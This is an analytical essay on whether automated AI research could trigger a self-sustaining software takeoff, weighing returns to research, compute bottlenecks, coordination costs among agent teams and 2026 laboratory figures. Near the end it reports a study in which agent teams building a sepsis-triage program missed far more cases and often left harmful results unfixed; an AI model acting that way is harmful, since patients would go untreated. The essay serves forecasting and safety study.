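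Estimates also differ on how much such gains would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress in this way would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in people's work would be enough.

The threshold is as uncertain as the observation because it assumes r = 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in research effort, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. So the conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining depends on which published estimate of software progress is right.

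An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points multiplied research productivity by 1.2 and the last eight multiplied it by another 3.3. The total gain is still fourfold, but each of the last eight points raised productivity by about 16%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

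### Whether r falls as software improves

A constant r can't stop a takeoff the way heat stops a reactor pulse. Growth keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows without ending if r is below 1. Diminishing returns would act like the reactor's feedback only if r started above 1 and fell as software improved. Physical limits guarantee that this happens eventually, so the question is whether it happens early.

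Some gains in AI research clearly can't be repeated. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and discovering that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. A growth spurt can end when such gains run out. But researchers have used up one-off gains throughout the history of AI and so far have found new ones, so the existence of one-off gains doesn't show that r is falling.

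The most direct evidence comes from a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. One explanation is that the agents quickly found all the improvements they were capable of finding.

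This shows sharply diminishing returns to spending more on the same agents. In a takeoff, however, the agents would also improve, and better ones might find improvements that these agents can't. To show that r falls, the experiment would have to show that each new generation of agents makes less additional progress than the one before. The published curve also comes from a single run on one small model.

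Other evidence suggests that returns are not diminishing. The capability index has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, which gives no sign that better algorithms are becoming less useful. If AI's contribution to research is growing with each point of capability, the feedback is currently getting stronger. It could weaken later, once AI does nearly all the work and little is left to automate.

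A gradual decline in r would be as hard to see in advance as an approaching ceiling. If λ starts 0.39 above β, as in Chan and colleagues' values, and each doubling of software quality reduces this difference by 0.02, progress would speed up for almost 20 doublings and peak at about 14 times its initial pace. It would return to the initial pace only after 39 doublings, when software would have used up nearly all the room to improve that Forethought thinks it has.

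Software that improves threefold each year doubles about eight times in five years. Over that time, the difference would shrink by only 0.16, and r would fall by roughly the same amount. Ho and Whitfill's intervals for r are 1.4 to 2.3 wide, so a brake of this strength could exist without anyone having noticed it. It would still allow growth of several hundred thousandfold before progress began to slow.

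### What the laboratories' figures show

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on research automation in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each category, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely without people.

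According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the total time its agents worked did not exceed that of its human researchers until June, but by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI had far more compute by then.

OpenAI's research workforce would have roughly quadrupled if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but an agent's day is probably worth less. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress is unlikely to grow as fast as these measurements.

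Both sets of figures measure inputs to research, namely how much of the work AI does and for how long. Estimating r also requires knowing how much progress the research produced and how much harder that progress made the next step. A laboratory could automate 90% of its research whether r is 0.7 or 1.9.

METR has come closest to measuring the output. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to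 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that r is above 1. Progress can speed up for other reasons, as it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast that April, around the time companies turned to models trained to reason at length. A speed-up caused by automation can also be temporary. At λ = 0.7, a fourfold increase in the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast whatever the value of β, but whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on r.

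Fermi faced the same problem with Chicago Pile-1, where a rising neutron count showed that the reaction was self-sustaining only if it kept rising while the control rod was held still. The equivalent evidence in AI research would be progress that kept accelerating after the share of automated work, the number of staff and the supply of chips had all stopped growing, but in 2026 all three were still rising.

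Companies are unlikely to hold research inputs constant just to measure their effects, so researchers need better data to separate those effects. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found almost no data on spending to run AI researchers, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the number of staff, estimates of r that count only people will be too high.

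## Whether a fixed supply of compute would stop the growth

An r above 1 would keep a takeoff going if research needed only labour. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a takeoff driven by software alone, the workforce grows while the number of chips it shares stays the same.

A laboratory reaches its compute limit when every chip is busy and new experiments have to wait. Experiments don't use up the chips, so this limit is more like a reactor's cooling than its fuel.

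### Three uses for the same chips

Laboratories use their research chips to run experiments, train the next model and run the AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues treat these uses separately because a shortage of compute for each would slow progress in a different way. Too little for experiments limits how many ideas researchers can test, too little for training limits the size of the next model, and too little for running AI systems limits the number of AI researchers.

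Better software directly relieves the shortage of AI researchers, and there could soon be very many of them even without it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models.

Experiments are a more likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

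### How a shortage caps the speed of research

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is high, additional researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, but if it is low, they mostly lengthen the wait for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. If each has a weight of one half, total research effort is

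F = (½Kᵐ + ½Lᵐ)^(1/m), where m = (σ − 1)/σ

F then takes the place of labour in the research equation. When σ is below 1, m is negative, so Lᵐ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K still at 1, F can never exceed

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no upper limit. Above 1 there is no limit either, and additional labour helps even more. With compute fixed, research effort rises as follows:

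| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |

(The first row is the harmonic mean from Benjamin Jones's model.)

The rows start with similar speedups but have very different caps. After a tenfold increase in labour, research would go 2.4 times as fast at σ = 0.7 and 2.9 times as fast at σ = 0.9. A laboratory could hardly tell these speedups apart, although the cap is 5 at σ = 0.7 and about 500 at σ = 0.9.

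The caps also depend on the weights. At σ = 0.7, giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the cap from 5 to 2.6, and a weight of one third raises it to 13. A laboratory could raise its cap somewhat by moving chips between jobs. If half its chips ran AI researchers at first, and better software then let those researchers run on very few chips, it could use nearly all its chips for experiments. That would double both K and the cap.

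These are caps on the rate of progress, so capability would keep rising. Suppose software at first improves at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that λ and β are both 1, and that unlimited labour immediately makes research five times as fast. Software would be about 10 times better after one year and more than 90 times better after ten. But by then it would be improving by only about 10% a year, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and research effort could no longer grow to compensate.

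Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1 and a fixed number of chips, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Progress would then also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

A σ of exactly 1 removes the cap but still weakens the feedback. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading laboratories. With σ at 1, adding labour alone would yield a third of the returns. Their central estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

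### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so if compute can easily replace labour, companies should have begun using far more compute per employee.

The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives a σ of 2.58, well above the level at which a shortage of chips would cap the speed of research.

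Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. This version measures how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

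Both versions use the same spending data, in which companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The price of a single calculation was falling relative to wages, so companies seemed to be replacing people with cheaper compute. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because the models were growing so quickly. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't replace it easily.

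The data don't show which version is right. If the simpler one were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The other version, however, relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely.

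The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Even in the simpler version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and would imply a cap of roughly 300 times the current speed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

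### The argument over experiments

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has argued that compute would be a strong bottleneck, by analogy with US manufacturing, where one study put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, Epoch wrote, a software-driven takeoff would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson quotes and disputes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would cap progress at about 30 times the current speed or higher.

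Davidson points out that in manufacturing studies the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by only about a factor of two, whereas a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its average one. The median guess was six times as fast. This is a reason to distrust the figure of 0.7, but guesses from eight people aren't a reliable replacement.

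Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that doubles its workforce may not have room for the new workers in the first year, but over decades its owners can redesign production around them. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to make such changes in days or weeks. They might change software and schedules that quickly, but if laboratories needed experiments to find out which new methods worked, the reorganisation would also have to wait for chips to run those experiments.

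He also finds the low caps implausible. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early and improve every part of the code, so he thinks they would probably make progress at least ten times as fast. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning, and accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the cap is low.

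Research needs compute to run experiments, and Davidson argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes 100 times as efficient and researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability, the same chips can run 100 times as many experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, and there is no cap even if σ is low. But if experiments have to keep up with the leading models, the models grow by the same factor, and the chips can run no more experiments than before.

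The outcome therefore depends on both σ and how large a useful experiment has to be. Davidson argues that experiments needn't be close to the frontier. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. He reasons that if these experiments were essential, software progress would have slowed, and it didn't.

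Davidson's strongest reason, by his own rough ranking, is that AI can be improved in several ways and only one of them needs to avoid the bottleneck. Even if researchers learned too little from small experiments, better scaffolding might improve AI a lot, or better models might help produce better training data. He presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how much each could improve AI.

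He put the chance of a very large software takeoff at 10–40% despite compute bottlenecks. Such a takeoff would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, with no new hardware.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Davidson's historical argument works only if software progress didn't depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that much of it did. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

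The largest improvement was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grew with scale. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute used by leading models in 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also mattered more at large scale, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7.

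These two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. For very small training runs, the gain might have been only about 20-fold, less than Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns). The study also didn't test improvements in training data, and it ends in 2023, before models that reason at length became common. But Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. Estimates of r that attribute all of this progress to research may therefore be too high for a takeoff on fixed compute.

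A shortage of compute could also make the best ideas harder to recognise. An algorithm that helps greatly at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Similarly, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a point set by the compute available for training. If that compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop rising, however many algorithms researchers discovered. This would limit capability itself, unlike the cap from a low σ.

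They also suggest how growth might continue if compute were fixed. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing and companies needed them. With a fixed supply, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories partly do now. The historical record can't show how well this would work, because the leading companies have never had to try it for long.

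### How fast the supply is growing

In practice, companies keep adding chips. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubled every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

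The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. After that, their compute could grow only a little faster than the world's supply.

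Larger investments also take longer to turn into working chips. Epoch AI gives these estimates:

| Step | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

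On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI's compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when Epoch estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Builders can also sometimes finish faster than usual. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

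Electricity is already scarce in places. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* quoted the head of a cloud company saying that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". AI computing now uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Money could become a constraint later. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Still, Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The pressure would increase once the laboratories could no longer take over other companies'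 compute. To keep quadrupling their own compute, they would then need the world's investment to more than double every year, which Epoch thinks would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Local opposition has also stopped some construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that opponents had blocked at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects over three years. That is about $28 billion a year, which is small compared with nearly $1 trillion of investment in one year. Opposition could matter more if it spread to the few sites that have enough power.

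### Whether AI progress tightens or loosens the shortage

Compute acts as negative feedback only if the shortage gets worse as AI improves. There are signs of this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Much of the demand comes from customers, whose work competes with research for the same chips.

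OpenAI's researchers recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at public prices. Epoch also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If research follows the same pattern, the supply of AI labour is growing faster than the compute for testing its ideas. This feedback acts quickly because a new agent can request an experiment within minutes of starting work.

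But AI progress also brings in money for more chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone were too weak to do so. They add that laboratories still fund most of their spending with investors' money, so the supply of chips depends on investors' expectations as well as AI revenue.

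New supply takes much longer to arrive than a shortage takes to develop, so a takeoff lasting a few months would have to run mostly on chips that already existed or that companies had already ordered. AI might shorten the wait by designing projects or controlling construction robots, but Epoch considers this very speculative and doesn't expect it to prevent a slowdown.

More chips raise the cap in proportion. If σ is 0.7 and the compute for experiments grows 2.5-fold a year, a cap of 5 times today's speed rises to 12.5 times after one year and 31 times after two. This assumes that useful experiments stay the same size. If experiments have to grow with the leading models, and laboratories also use their new chips to train larger models, the number of experiments they can run may not increase.

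## Whether coordination costs would stop the growth

Even with plenty of chips, an automated laboratory would have to organise its workforce. Millions of AI researchers can speed up progress only if the work is parallelizable, meaning that many of them can usefully do it at the same time. Adding researchers brings three kinds of cost:

- Duplicated work: two researchers make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.
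- Communication and integration: researchers spend time telling one another what they have done and fitting the pieces together.
- Steps in a fixed order: some work can't start until other work finishes, however many researchers are free.

When researchers duplicate each other's work, each additional researcher adds less output, as with a λ below 1 in the research equation, but total output keeps rising. Steps that must be done in a fixed order cap total output, and communication between researchers can make it fall as more are added.

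### Brooks's law

In the 1960s, Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which ran late even though IBM kept adding programmers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Experienced programmers had to stop work to train the newcomers, and someone had to divide up the work again.

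The larger team also had to communicate more. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 people form 28 pairs, 32 people form 496, and a million AI researchers would form about 500 billion. Some tasks can't be divided at all. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women take part.

Brooks admitted that his law was a drastic simplification. Newcomers need training only once, so on a long project their work can make up for the time it takes. Two team members spend time on coordination only if they need to talk, which a good division of labour can often avoid.

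### When more workers produce less

In the 1990s the performance engineer Neil Gunther devised a formula for computers that slow down when someone adds processors. It can describe a team too. If one worker produces 1 unit, N workers produce

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The parameter a measures how much workers hold one another up by waiting for a shared step. The parameter b measures the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent. If both are zero, N workers do N times the work of one. If only b is zero, output levels off at 1/a. But if b is even slightly above zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) and then falls. With a at 0.02:

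| Workers | Output with b = 0 | Output with b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 22 |
| 99 | 33 | 25 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 |

With b at 0.0001, output peaks at about 99 workers, who together do the work of 25, then falls so far that 10,000 workers produce slightly less than one worker alone.

These parameters are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If better tools divided b by 100, the peak would move to about 990 workers, but they would do the work of only 45, because they would still wait for shared steps. Dividing both parameters by 100 would let 1,000 workers do the work of about 455. Tests on small teams would reveal little about b, because the two columns are almost the same at ten workers.

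In Gunther's formula, output peaks at a certain number of workers, and each worker added beyond that point reduces it. If AI research followed this pattern, a growing workforce would eventually slow the research that makes it grow. This drop in output is the closest match in AI research to a reactor's negative temperature coefficient. Diminishing returns and scarce chips make each additional researcher less useful, but they don't reduce total output.

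However, a laboratory can stop adding agents to a team at 99 and start a second team, whereas a reactor can't avoid heating its fuel. Ten teams working on ten unrelated problems would do ten times the work of one. Output would then fall only if managers didn't notice the peak. If they did, the formula would limit how much effort a single problem can absorb, and how much coordination costs slowed growth would depend on how many separate problems AI research contains.

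### Trammell's limit on parallel research

In the research equation, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor whether it grows from ten to twenty or from one billion to two billion, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

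Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, models this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as another example.

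In his model, the scarcer of two things limits progress: research input, or the technology for dividing the work and recombining the results. Trammell thinks that research input has usually been scarcer in the past. Automation could reverse this by making researchers suddenly abundant. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard models hold.
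- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

The research equation gives a rough estimate of how fast parallelization technology must improve. Suppose r is 1.39, the automated workforce doubles whenever software quality doubles, and parallelization technology is already the scarcer input. Progress then keeps accelerating only if each doubling of software quality raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by more than 65%, a factor of 2^(1/r). At 65% the growth rate stays constant, and below that growth slows. If r is 1.2, the threshold rises to 78%. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but no longer sufficient.

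Trammell expects AI agents to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. There would still be a limit on that number, though, and raising it again would be another research problem.

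Copies of the same model also tend to approach problems in similar ways, which makes them more likely to duplicate each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on automated AI training research, cites evidence that agents with the same model, tools and context behave alike. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to modify than brains.

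Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see at what size additional agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, then improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes. The fixed period matters because later improvements are harder to find. METR's experiment on the same problem followed agents as they spent more money, so it couldn't separate that difficulty from the losses from working in parallel. Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that depend on one another probably had to be found in order.

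### What happens as teams of agents grow

The closest thing so far to Trammell's experiment is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which included speeding up programs for AI chips and formalising mathematics. Agents on a team shared a forum and had no manager. Wang and colleagues tried large teams on four tasks. On each, the score rose unevenly as the team grew, then fell between 64 and 100 agents. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

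Collaboration helped small teams. On eight of the 12 tasks, a team of ten outscored the best of ten independent agents on average. Agents copied good solutions quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think this copying also made large teams settle on one approach. If so, the fall came more from duplicated thinking than from communication overhead, which b represents in Gunther's formula.

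The evidence for the fall is weak. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times per task, with a fairly small model. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have moved the peak.

Splitting a workforce into separate teams avoids the fall, but the gains are small if every team works on the same problem. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. Going from 10 teams to 10,000 therefore improves the best result by less than 2.5 standard deviations on average. That gain also requires a reliable way to tell which result is best.

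Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. The best teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where different agents could look into news, filings and operations separately. At planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Each step depended on the one before, so the teams invented unnecessary jobs, such as having one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory. Averaged over all the tasks, teams had practically no advantage.

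Teams also tended to do worse than single agents once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern continued, better models would gain less from teamwork, and coordination would limit growth more as AI improved. But the teams' messages used up part of a fixed computing budget, whereas new agents in a takeoff would add computing power. The largest teams had only four agents, and the statistical model explained less than half of the variation in performance.

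*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) starts from Brooks's count of communicating pairs and varies the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development projects. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to coordination, but tokens per agent measure resource use rather than output, and an idle agent uses hardly any tokens.

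How a team is organised matters as well as its size. Among Wang and colleagues' teams of ten, those with a manager did worse than those without one on the three tasks where both were tested. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, however, teams with a coordinator did best. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that sharing experience worked better when agents also had specialised roles. Agents with such roles wrote programs for AI chips that took 1% to 34% less time to run than programs by agents that only shared experience.

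Some apparent limits disappear when the agents work differently. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues compared one agent with four parallel agents at equal cost. The parallel agents did better on three of four tasks but no better on the fourth, training a small language model, which was the task most like AI research. Both single agents and teams eventually stopped making much progress. By then they stuck closely to their earlier attempts, and one team's typical edit had shrunk from about 150 lines to 30.

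Tan and colleagues then erased the agents' history and restarted them from the best solution so far. On a programming-contest problem, a stalled team improved by another 9.2% after a restart, compared with 1.4% for a team that continued without one, and the restarted team spent about 40% less. With such restarts, a team also beat the single agent at training the language model. The apparent shortage of ideas was therefore partly caused by the agents' accumulated history, and the stall in METR's NanoGPT experiment could have a similar cause. Later restarts gained less than the first, however, so erasing the history delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

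More agents can also help when their equipment grows with them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), which automates robotics research, adding pairs of agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a successful way to control the robots. An AI laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would be adding agents without adding equipment.

### Putting the pieces together

A team can finish every part of a project and still produce a bad result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

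Teams usually wrote programs that missed more cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. Each programmer concentrated on its own part. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed harmful results, they were less likely to fix them. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles, these differences explained much less of the gap, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap of the five models on the first task, had the smallest.

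Reviewing one another's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it. The problem was therefore easy to fix, at least in a team of nine, but somebody had to notice it first. In AI research, a flaw that no agent treated as its responsibility could slow progress later, as a delayed poison slows a chain reaction.

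The gap between finished parts and finished products also appears in ordinary software development. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

If coding had originally taken about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding could then raise them by only 56%. The calculation is rough because the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase, which is the top of a range, and because the remaining work includes deciding what to build as well as coordination. But it illustrates that the amount of code can be a misleading measure of research progress.

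Large mathematical proofs are the best evidence on the other side. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and people wrote none of the mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

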